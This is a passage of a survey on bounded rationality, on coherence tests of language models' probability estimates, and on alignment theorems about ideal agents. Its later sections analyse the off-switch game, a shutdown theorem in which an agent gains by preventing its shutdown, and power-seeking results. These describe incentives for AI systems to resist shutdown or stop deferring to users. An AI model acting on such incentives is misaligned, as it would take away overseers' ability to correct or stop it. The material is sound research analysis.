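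In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad (2023) argues that rationality depends on the thinker's limits and environment, and that philosophers should pay more attention to methods of inquiry, not only to the resulting beliefs. Simple rules are often rational because they save effort. Sometimes they are also more accurate than complicated methods, which can fit random noise in small data sets. A good method may occasionally produce incoherent beliefs, and avoiding them might require a method that is worse overall.

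Jennifer Carr objected that theories like this arbitrarily treat limited memory, but not overconfidence, as an excuse, although both are human limitations. Thorstad answers that we should hold fixed a person's cognitive architecture, meaning the features that stay constant over time and across tasks. This includes the capacity of working memory but not its current contents. Overconfidence usually results from how someone uses the architecture, so it remains open to criticism.

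Thorstad's line resembles the one between the machine M and the program l, but it is harder to draw for a trained neural network. The network's numerical weights are usually fixed while it answers a question, but its developers can change them with more training. Whether the weights count as architecture depends on whether one is judging the network's answer or the developers' work.

Thorstad also distinguishes standards from perfect states. Accuracy is a standard, and one can use it to compare the methods a person could actually follow without describing a perfect believer. This avoids Daoust's problem of the missing counterpart.

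### Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

Russell and Subramanian assume that the designer can assign probabilities to environments. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has been developing a theory for agents that cannot fully describe their environment. Kosoy sees AI alignment largely as a learning problem, in which AI systems must learn about the world, their users and one another. Most learning theory assumes that the learner's hypotheses include the true environment. This assumption, like Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth, is hard to satisfy when the environment contains agents similar to the learner.

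*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies hypotheses that describe the environment only partly. In each round, the learner chooses an action, sees an outcome and receives a reward. A hypothesis gives a set of possible probability distributions for each action's outcomes, and an adversary chooses one from the set. For example, under one hypothesis the left lever's average reward might be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, while the right lever's is 0.5. The left lever guarantees an average of only 0.4, so the right lever gives the best guarantee, 0.5.

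If V* is the best guarantee under the true hypothesis, the learner's regret over T rounds is

R_T = T × V* − the expected total reward

The learner does not know which hypothesis is true, but it should eventually earn about V* per round. If the adversary happens to be generous and the left lever pays 0.9, the learner need not earn that much. This goal is weaker, and so more realistic, than matching an agent that knows everything about the environment.

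Kosoy had already shown that learners could achieve regret proportional to √T for a large class of such problems, but not with a reasonable amount of computation. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with a learner that runs in polynomial time. In this case, the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball, in any number of dimensions, and linear equations describe the average outcomes that each action allows. The learner's regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do much better. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. Their first method had regret of about T^(2/3), which would be 10,000. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √T.

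In the first method, the learner keeps a set of average outcomes that it considers possible for each action. It chooses the action with the best guarantee according to that set and repeats it for a block of rounds. If the average outcome lies in the set, the learner has received roughly the reward it expected. Otherwise, the learner enlarges the set and chooses again. Each enlargement increases the set's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only logarithmically. The improved method can end a block early when the outcomes are far from what the learner expected.

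Kosoy and Pathak require the regret to grow no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. If they required only that the average regret approach 0, a designer could satisfy the time limit by having the program put off its slow calculations until so many rounds had passed that the calculations counted as fast relative to T. The same kind of delay makes coherence in the limit too weak a condition on credences.

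Small changes make the problem NP-hard: having the outcomes form a simplex (the general version of a triangle) instead of a ball, using certain sets of actions with flat sides, or making the equations slightly more complicated. In all these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give a case in which such an agent could easily find the best action, but learning to do well is hard. A theory that counted only the observations needed would not distinguish these cases from the one with a fast learner.

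### What the designer has to know

These theories don't assume that the agent has unlimited computing power, but they still assume that its designer knows a great deal. Russell and Subramanian's main calculations require the expected reward and running time of every procedure, and the probability of each possible deadline. If these figures are wrong, programs that seem equally good may perform differently. In their example, "medium only" and "quick, then medium" are both worth 0.25. If the deadline always arrives after 4 seconds, the first program is worth nothing and the second is worth 0.2. The designer would have no reason to prefer the second program unless they considered that the assumed deadlines might be wrong.

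Russell and Subramanian show that a designer can learn some of this information. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of its expected reward is within δ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most ε + 2δ. This result assumes that the designer already knows the running times and the distribution of deadlines. It also assumes that the situations used for learning come from the same fixed distribution as later ones, so it would not cover an agent whose actions change the situations it meets.

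Kosoy and Pathak's learner needs less information about the environment. It does not require a probability for each hypothesis or a complete description of the world, but it must be given the reward function, the number of rounds, and a set of hypotheses that includes a true partial description. The model also excludes irreversible disasters, because the learner's mistakes cannot change which actions and outcomes are possible later.

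The designer of a bounded-optimal agent also needs to know V(l, M, **E**) for each program. For a complicated program, the designer usually cannot work out this value in advance and has to rely on tests and partial proofs. The designer is therefore logically uncertain about which program is best, even if the chosen program never has to reason about its own limits.

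## How far language models are from coherent belief

Language models, which people now use to make forecasts and find proofs, are bounded reasoners that researchers can test directly. No finite record of credences can violate the logical induction criterion, so researchers apply ordinary Dutch book tests to short lists of sentences whose logical relations they already know.

### Getting a credence out of a model

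Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compare three ways of finding a model's credence:

- Ask the model to state a probability.
- Read the probabilities that the model calculates for its next word, and divide the figure for "true" by the total for "true" and "false".
- Ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

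Different methods can give very different estimates of a model's credence. For the model that Matta and colleagues studied most closely, the first two methods gave figures near certainty for almost every answer, while the third gave figures across the whole range. Counting answers measures how much they vary, which matches the model's credence only if the answers vary in proportion to its uncertainty. Technical errors can also invalidate results. Dragonevskiy discarded a first run because a Cyrillic letter used as an answer option clashed with the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers.

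### The largest guaranteed profit

Suppose a model has credence 0.6 in φ and 0.5 in not-φ, the figures in an example from Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. A bettor sells the model half of a $1 ticket on each sentence, for 30 cents and 25 cents. Exactly one of the half-tickets pays 50 cents, so the bettor gains 5 cents whichever sentence is true. The two halves add up to one ticket, so the guaranteed profit is 0.05 per unit staked. For credences p in φ and q in not-φ, the best guaranteed profit is

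|p + q − 1| / 2

If the credences add up to less than 1, the bettor buys both half-tickets instead of selling them.

For a longer list of sentences, the bettor chooses a stake on each one, as in the general Dutch book argument, but the sizes of the stakes can total at most 1. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee whichever sentences are true.

This profit equals the distance from the model's credences to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any one credence. In the example, the two credences must fall by 0.1 in total to become coherent. Lowering each by 0.05 keeps the largest change as small as possible, so the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45.

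One half of the general proof starts from coherent prices, at which nobody can guarantee a profit. If every price then moves by at most d, a bettor who stakes one unit gains at most d from the change, so the guaranteed profit is at most d. The other half uses the minimax theorem from game theory to show that some set of bets always guarantees a profit equal to the full distance. Adding sentences to the list can raise the score but never lower it.

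### Bettors who compare a few sentences

Checking whether credences in a long list of sentences are coherent is NP-complete, so Dragonevskiy limits the bettor to k related sentences at a time. With k = 2, the bettor can compare the model's credences in a sentence and its negation, or in the same sentence posed in two formats. With k = 3, it can also check the credence in "A and B" against the credences in A and B separately.

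Dragonevskiy tested four models that are small by 2026 standards, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The test used 600 groups of sentences about subjects such as capital cities, mountain heights and invented objects. Two of the question formats gave usable answers. One asked for yes or no in Russian, and the other asked for true or false in English. The table gives the guaranteed profit per unit staked.

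| Model | All groups within a format (median) | Negation, Russian / English (median) | Same sentence across formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.472 / 0.165 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.177 / 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.038 / 0.105 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.052 / 0.117 | 0.070 |

In the first column, the models look close to coherent. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to treat incoherence as negligible if every model's median was below 0.05, and all four were. But a model can pass most of these checks by assigning credence 1 to every sentence, which satisfies the rules for paraphrases and for "and" and fails only on negation.

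The negation score cannot exceed 0.5, so the smallest model's 0.472 in Russian means its credences in a sentence and its negation typically added up to almost 0 or almost 2. The profit across formats is half the difference between the two credences, so 0.151 means they differed by about 30 percentage points on average. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals but had median scores of 0.43 to 0.48 on mountains and rivers. Most of its credences were close to 0 or 1, so some of its apparent coherence only reflected confidence. Dragonevskiy looked for these patterns after seeing the main result, which makes them weaker evidence than the planned test.

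### Training against the bettor

Dragonevskiy then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions while penalizing it for the profit of the best two-sentence bettor. On sentences not used in training, the median negation profit fell from 0.237 to 0.003. Training on the facts without the penalty raised it to 0.331.

In two of the four runs with the bettor, the model became coherent by adopting credences that no longer tracked the truth, and it did no better than chance on simple chains of reasoning. Dragonevskiy found that the model collapsed either to credence 0.5 in everything or to extreme credences that agreed with one another but not with the facts. The bettor cannot penalize either outcome, because both are coherent.

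A second experiment added a penalty for the squared error on sentences whose truth was known. The median negation profit was 0.0015, against 0.282 without either penalty, and the mean profit across formats was 0.041, against 0.116. Factual accuracy was about the same, at 85% against 83%. Eight of the ten runs met the stability requirement. With the accuracy penalty but no bettor, the negation profit was 0.118 and the profit across formats was 0.137, so the bettor produced all of the improvement across formats and much of the improvement on negation.

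The method also worked on a model from another family. With the 7-billion-parameter model, one run in four collapsed at the original settings, but none of the four later runs with adjusted settings did. All these experiments used sentences built from templates, so they don't show that the method works on ordinary text.

Replacing a model's credences with the nearest coherent ones requires no training, but it is less reliable. When Dragonevskiy did this for pairs of credences in the same sentence, the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 47%. This can happen even when the total squared error falls. If a model has credences of 0.4 and 0.9 in a false sentence under two phrasings, moving both to 0.65 lowers the error from 0.97 to 0.845, but both credences then favour the wrong answer.

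### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy also proves that even a perfect predictor of text can answer the same question differently depending on the style of the text. Suppose two authors write equal amounts of text. The first always asserts φ and writes formally 80% of the time. The second always asserts not-φ and writes formally 20% of the time. A perfect predictor then assigns probability 0.8 that a formal text asserts φ, and 0.2 that an informal text does.

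If someone treats these figures as credences in φ, a bettor can buy a $1 ticket on φ at the informal-style price of 20 cents and sell one at the formal-style price of 80 cents. The payouts cancel, so the bettor gains 60 cents whether or not φ is true, or 0.3 per unit staked. More data or a larger model would not close the gap, because the perfect predictor has the same gap.

Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor is right to condition on style, which is evidence about the author, but points out that a user's choice of style or language usually has nothing to do with whether φ is true. The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are correct probabilities for what a text will assert. They are a problem only when somebody reads them as the model's opinion about φ.

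The theorem therefore shows that training a model only to predict text need not give it one stable credence per sentence. The differences in the table may have other causes, since the tested models had further training after learning to predict text and may have been worse at one of the two formats.

### Larger and newer models

In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that language models broke simple probability rules in much the same ways as people. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 uncertain claims. When they asked the model directly for probabilities, the total for a claim and its negation, which should be 100%, was off by more than 10 percentage points in 59% of cases.

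In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the largest guaranteed profit from betting against each of fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked 14 related questions about the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate.

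GPT-OSS-120B's coherence depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked their questions. Irrelevant remarks, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, could increase its incoherence about tenfold. Asking all 14 questions together, rather than one at a time, removed nearly all of the incoherence.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models a harder test, in which the answer depends on something they have to infer. Suppose a model thinks a news source is careful with probability 0.7, and that a report is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. Its credence in the report should then be

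0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

Potash asked for each of these figures separately. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. DeepSeek used more than 30 times as much text per answer as the two most coherent models, so longer reasoning did not explain the difference.

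When Filbry and colleagues tested how language models revise their credences, the models generally broke Bayes's rule if they answered without reasoning first. Recent reasoning models calculated the exact results in simpler cases, and they came close in cases that have no exact formula when they could run code.

Exact coherence is still rare. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at most 0.21% of the cases it measured met all its conditions exactly. But the median distance to the nearest coherent set of credences was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points for each credence, depending on the subject.

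### Coherence and calibration

Credences are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that sentences with credence 0.7 are true 70% of the time. Kato (2026) shows in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that neither calibration nor coherence guarantees the other. For example, a weather model that gives rain a credence of 0.9 every day, and no rain 0.1, is coherent, but it is badly calibrated in a place where it rains one day in ten.

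Conversely, a model can be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose an event happens half the time, and a model always predicts it correctly, with credence 1 or 0, but always gives its negation credence 0.5. Each set of credences matches the frequencies, but the two credences always add up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1. Matta and colleagues found a similar mismatch in practice. When they measured confidence by repeated answers, a model was less confident about a logically easier question than about a harder one in 31% of cases.

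Incoherence can still prove some miscalibration even when nobody knows the right answers. Kato cites a commercial model whose probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average. At most one label can be correct each time, so the true frequencies cannot add up to more than 1, and the model's probabilities must be too high overall. An incoherence score of zero does not prove that a model is well calibrated. Researchers can measure coherence and train models to be more coherent, but they need to know some of the right answers to find out whether a coherent model is also accurate.

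### Confidence about unsolved mathematics

Most of these tests use sentences with simple logical relations and uncertain facts. Logical uncertainty is harder to test because researchers need mathematical questions that the model hasn't settled.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a test in which models filled gaps in proofs and rated their confidence. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating, its confidence differed from its success rate by less than one percentage point. The difference was 5 points for Claude 4.5 Opus and 12 for Gemini 3.1. Some other models' ratings were usually off by 70 to 90 points.

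Results were much worse on open conjectures. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 62%, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled only nine.

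The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. But it settled 6 of the 26 problems to which it gave at least 70%, and only 3 of the other 61. A mathematician could therefore use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

Choosing problems with high estimates probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because it favours problems whose estimates are too high. The estimates also concern whether the model will find a proof or a counterexample, not whether the conjecture is true. A model could be well calibrated about which conjectures are true and still badly overestimate its ability to prove them. To test its calibration about truth, researchers would have to record the model's probability that each conjecture is true before anyone settles it.

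## Alignment arguments that start from ideal agents

Today's language models are at best roughly coherent, but several well-known arguments about future AI systems start from agents that are perfectly coherent or always act optimally. Each argument relies on a theorem about such agents and applies the conclusion to machines that may fall short of the ideal. That step is sound only if the conclusion also holds for agents that make mistakes, and is most useful when we know how large the mistakes can be.

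### Coherence arguments for expected utility

Many people expect advanced AI to act as an expected-utility maximizer. Their usual support is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. *Math for AI safety* lists its four conditions:

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
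3. Continuity: small changes in the probabilities do not abruptly reverse a preference.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a coin toss between L and N to a coin toss between M and N.

If all four hold, one can give every outcome a utility so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

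The theorem gives no reason to think that a real agent will meet its conditions. People argue that real agents will tend to meet them because agents that don't can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. Starting with tea, it pays to swap for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, and ends up with the same drink and three cents less. Over time, competition may favour agents without such cycles, even if nobody designed them to maximize anything.

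This argument works only if someone can find the cycle. With 20 options there are only 1,140 sets of three, and a rival can check them all. But if each option is a package of 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 10^30 options, and a rival with less computing power than the agent may never find a cycle among them.

The theorem also assumes that the agent recognises a lottery under any description, which is a form of logical omniscience. An agent that takes 20 cents for a ticket paying $1 if a distant digit of π has a particular value may be giving up a guaranteed dollar without knowing it. As with the earlier bets on π, only a buyer who knows the digit can be sure of profiting.

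An AI system that out-computes everyone around it would therefore face little pressure from exploitation by them. The pressure would have to come from other AI systems of similar power, or from waste, since an agent with cyclical preferences can use up its resources switching among the same options even without an opponent. Either could remove some inconsistencies, but not those that waste little and that no rival can find. For example, no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, even though the inductor is not fully coherent on any day.

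An agent can also avoid repeated exploitation without acquiring a utility function. If the tea drinker refuses to pay for anything it has already traded away, it loses at most two cents. Its preferences are still cyclical, so no utility function can represent them.

Even full coherence would not be enough to support the argument. The outcomes in the theorem can be entire histories of the world, so a vending machine counts as maximizing expected utility if we assign utility 1 to every history in which it behaves as it does and 0 to all others. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about Savage's version of the theorem, which derives the agent's beliefs as well as its utilities. It may be possible to assign both to an agent that acts entirely at random. For safety, we want to know whether a system's utilities give it reasons to gain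 money or control, and the four conditions don't restrict this.

For a bounded agent, the argument supports only the prediction that it will lack inconsistencies that rivals can easily find and repeatedly exploit. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions with a numerical reward, is a more direct reason to expect AI systems to pursue objectives.

### The off-switch game

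An agent that cares about outcomes often has a reason to interfere with its off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem by Elliott Thornley in which an agent can try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to press it. Suppose these choices make the chance of shutdown 10%, 50% and 90%, and the agent values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 4. Trying to prevent the press has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, compared with 7 for leaving the button alone and 4.6 for trying to press it, so the agent would try to prevent the press. If the two values were reversed, it would try to press the button itself.

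This result requires little idealization, because the agent only has to see which choice makes its preferred outcome more likely. But it does assume that the agent doesn't object to tampering in itself.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed a machine that wants whatever its user wants but is unsure what that is. The machine has three choices:

- Act without asking, which gives the user some utility U that the machine does not know.
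- Switch itself off, which gives 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The user then either allows it, for a utility of U, or switches the machine off, for 0.

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the user allows an action exactly when its utility to the user, U, is not negative, then waiting for the user's decision is never worse for the machine than its other choices. Waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative.

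*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, she gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

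The gain of 8 comes from the bookings that Alice prevents. There is a 40% chance that she would dislike the hotel, by 20 on average, and 0.4 × 20 = 8. In general, the machine's gain from waiting is the smaller of two quantities:

E[U given U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U given U < 0] × P(U < 0)

The first is what the machine would lose by switching itself off instead of waiting, and the second is what it would lose by acting without asking.

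Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. I. J. Good's 1967 proof assumes an ideal Bayesian, who maximizes expected utility and is certain to revise credences by conditioning. Neth argues that AI systems may not meet these assumptions. Exact conditioning is NP-hard, so real machines will at best approximate it, and a machine that assigns a nonzero probability to updating wrongly should sometimes refuse free information. Designers might also want a machine to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such a machine may avoid evidence because the evidence could be misleading.

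These objections matter less if Alice never errs and her button works. Asking then gives U whenever U is positive and 0 whenever it is negative, so it is at least as good as the alternatives whatever U is. Even a very cautious decision rule would still favour asking, and Rob doesn't have to update on anything, because Alice's decision takes effect directly. The argument therefore depends mostly on idealizing the user as someone who never errs and has a perfect connection to the machine.

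Neth's objection is much stronger if there is a small chance that Rob mistakes Alice's "yes" for a "no" or the reverse, either because the line is noisy or because Rob mishandles a clear answer. The table compares booking with asking when Rob makes no such errors, then gives the error rate above which Rob does better by booking without asking. Neth uses the first two ranges, and the third continues the pattern.

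| Possible value of the hotel | Book at once | Ask, with no errors | Error rate above which booking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

If there are no misunderstandings, Rob always gains by asking, even when 99% sure that Alice wants the hotel. But at 99%, the gain is so small that about one misunderstanding in 10,000 conversations would cancel it.

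Mistakes by the user have the same effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the user decides wrongly with probability e. Waiting for the user's decision is worth 10(p − e), and acting without it is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is therefore better only if e is less than 1 − p, the machine's own chance of being wrong. If the user errs 12% of the time, the machine waits when it is 80% sure that the action is good but not when it is 90% sure.

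Later work relaxed the assumptions in other ways. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows how to calculate the machine's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the user is boundedly rational, a machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the user's preferences. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the machine may have information that the user doesn't. It sometimes avoids shutdown even when the user is perfectly rational, and letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the machine defer less.

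Bounded machines with fallible users are not guaranteed to defer. Such a machine defers only when it expects the user's decision to prevent more harm than the user's mistakes and any misunderstandings would cause. Its incentive to defer weakens as it becomes more certain of what the user wants. It therefore has the least reason to preserve its off switch when it is confident and wrong, which is when the switch is most valuable.

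### Power-seeking theorems

Thornley's agent had specified preferences. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what agents would do under most of the reward functions they might have. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model with a finite set of states in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step it lies in the future.

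They define the power of a state s as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of (V*(s) − R(s))

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward of an optimal policy starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent cannot control it. Suppose each state's reward is a random number from 0 to 1. A shutdown state that the agent cannot leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can stay, or move to a second state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

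The main argument swaps rewards between states. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and it can either go left and be shut down or go right and choose among 99 other final states. Across all the ways to assign 100 different rewards to the 100 final states, shutdown gets the highest reward in 1%, so going right is optimal in the other 99%. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for environments where one choice leads to a copy of everything another choice offers, plus more. They point out that many environments in which an agent can be shut down have this structure.

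The theorem assumes exact optimality, and the 2019 paper left extending the theory to the policies that real systems learn to future work. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), works on this extension.

Some imperfect agents behave the same way. Suppose the agent examines only ten of the 100 final states, picked at random, and goes to the best of them. Across all arrangements of the rewards, it still ends up in shutdown only 1% of the time. The swapping argument requires only that the agent's choices follow the rewards when somebody moves them around, so it holds even though this agent often misses the best state.

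Other imperfect agents behave differently. An agent that considers only the next step compares one state on the left with one on the right, so if the rewards are random, it is equally likely to go either way, however many options lie further along the right-hand path. Another agent might accept shutdown, the nearest final state, whenever its reward is within 0.5 of the best available. If the rewards are random numbers from 0 to 1, this agent chooses shutdown about 51% of the time instead of 1%. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on how an agent falls short of optimality.

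*Math for AI safety* cites Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* to warn that an agent trained to maximize a reward function often doesn't adopt that function as its goal, especially in situations unlike its training. If so, the share of reward functions that favour seeking power may differ from the share of trained systems that seek it. Developers also don't choose reward functions at random. If they train a system on thousands of examples in which it accepts shutdown, we can't predict its behaviour from the 99% figure.

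*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) studies the question using finite decision trees with arbitrary utilities for the final outcomes. It finds an important truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but argues that such results are more likely to predict what future AI systems do if those systems will have chances to gain absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense because an agent with complete control can bring about whatever it wants, while a small gain in power may not be worth what the agent gives up to get it.

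The theorem therefore gives a reason to worry about agents that plan ahead and whose goals nobody has deliberately shaped. Applying it to a particular trained system requires separate evidence about the goals that training produces and how the system plans.

### Agents that must contain a model of their world

Richens and colleagues begin with imperfect agents. They consider an agent that people can give many different goals, each a sequence of subgoals whose number is the goal's depth. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They call these agents bounded, but the bound is on performance rather than computing power, so their theorem covers an agent with a slow computer as long as it performs well enough.

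Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that one can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, and that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The agent's policy therefore determines an approximate model of its environment. If P is 0.5, the depth is 201 and the failure rate is 0.1, the model's error is at most about 0.05. If the agent achieves its goals at only a tenth of the best possible rate, this limit rises to about 0.16, but increasing the depth to 2,001 lowers it to 0.05.

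The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 35% of the time. An experimenter gives a robot the goal "either the door opens at most k times in 20 pulls, or it opens more than k times", and the robot's first action commits it to one of the two. The probability of at most 6 openings is 0.42, and the probability of at most 7 is 0.60. An optimal robot therefore chooses "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. From the switch at 7, the experimenter can estimate the lever's success rate as 7/20 = 0.35.

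An imperfect robot might choose the less likely bet when the two are close. With a failure rate of 0.2, it can do this only if that bet is at least 80% as likely as the other. The less likely bet is 71% as likely at k = 6 and 66% at k = 7, so this robot still switches at 7. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would lie between 0.30 and 0.40. The theorem shows how the conclusion weakens as the agent's failure rate rises.

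Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents they trained in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which made the theorem's guarantee trivial. Even so, the average error of the estimates fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The bound is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the depth is 201 and the failure rate is 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.0033, more than three times P itself. An agent can therefore be good at these goals without knowing how likely a rare accident is. The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent's choices need not reveal anything about P if the agent cares only about the immediate result of its first action.

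*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent never randomizes and that it sees the complete state of the world. If the agent randomizes, its failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that chooses between two bets by tossing a coin succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. In the earlier example, with a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error for a randomizing agent is guaranteed to be at most about 0.08.

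The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true states and an agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing it. After choosing its bet, an agent can succeed as often as possible by moving at random, because nothing penalizes delay. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the theorem false, and that an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden world if the goals referred only to what it observes.

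Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already proved a similar result for agents that cope with changes in their environment. Suppose drug B cures half of all patients, while drug A cures 80% of those without a certain gene and 20% of those with it. The best choice changes from A to B when the share of patients with the gene rises to 50%. An observer who knows the other cure rates and sees a doctor switch at that point can work out that A cures 20% of patients with the gene. If the doctor's cure rate may be up to 3 percentage points below the best possible, the switch could come anywhere between 45% and 55%, and the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 13% to 25%.

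The doctor's shortfall is an example of regret. When regret is small, the error in the causal model grows in proportion to it, and when there is no regret, the model is exact. The theorem requires the agent to cope with a large family of changes, and it holds for almost all environments. It also assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility, though Richens and Everitt expect that one could drop this assumption.

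The 2025 theorem and its extensions assume that the environment's rules never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The second assumption excludes permanent shutdown and every irreversible accident. The power-seeking argument compares a shutdown state that the agent can't leave with other final states, so the two results apply to different kinds of environment.

Here, "contains" means that the agent's policy determines the model, so an observer could calculate the model by asking the agent enough questions. The axioms of arithmetic determine the distant digits of π in the same sense. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. An observer also couldn't tell from a model of the environment what the agent will want when nobody has given it a goal.

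An agent's past behaviour may not be enough for overseers to predict what it will do in new conditions, even if it chooses optimally according to its own model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes such an agent, a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work in its training environment. It then treats patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models can agree about everything in the training data and yet favour different treatments for these patients. On a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1, the AI's estimate of one treatment's advantage over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

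### Why an error term matters

One can apply the world-model theorems to an imperfect agent by entering its failure rate in a formula that shows how much of the conclusion still holds. Similarly, adding the user's error rate to the off-switch game shows when the machine stops deferring. In both cases, the ideal agent has a failure or error rate of zero, and the mathematics also covers higher rates.

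The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, as stated, applies only to agents whose preferences meet all four of its conditions, and nothing follows about an agent that nearly meets them. Turner and colleagues' theorem, in its original form, is about exactly optimal policies. It may still hold for many weaker agents, like the one that examines ten final states, but somebody has to show this for each kind of agent, and it fails for the agent that accepts a nearby shutdown. The theory of the second best is another reason not to assume that an agent close to an ideal will act like it.

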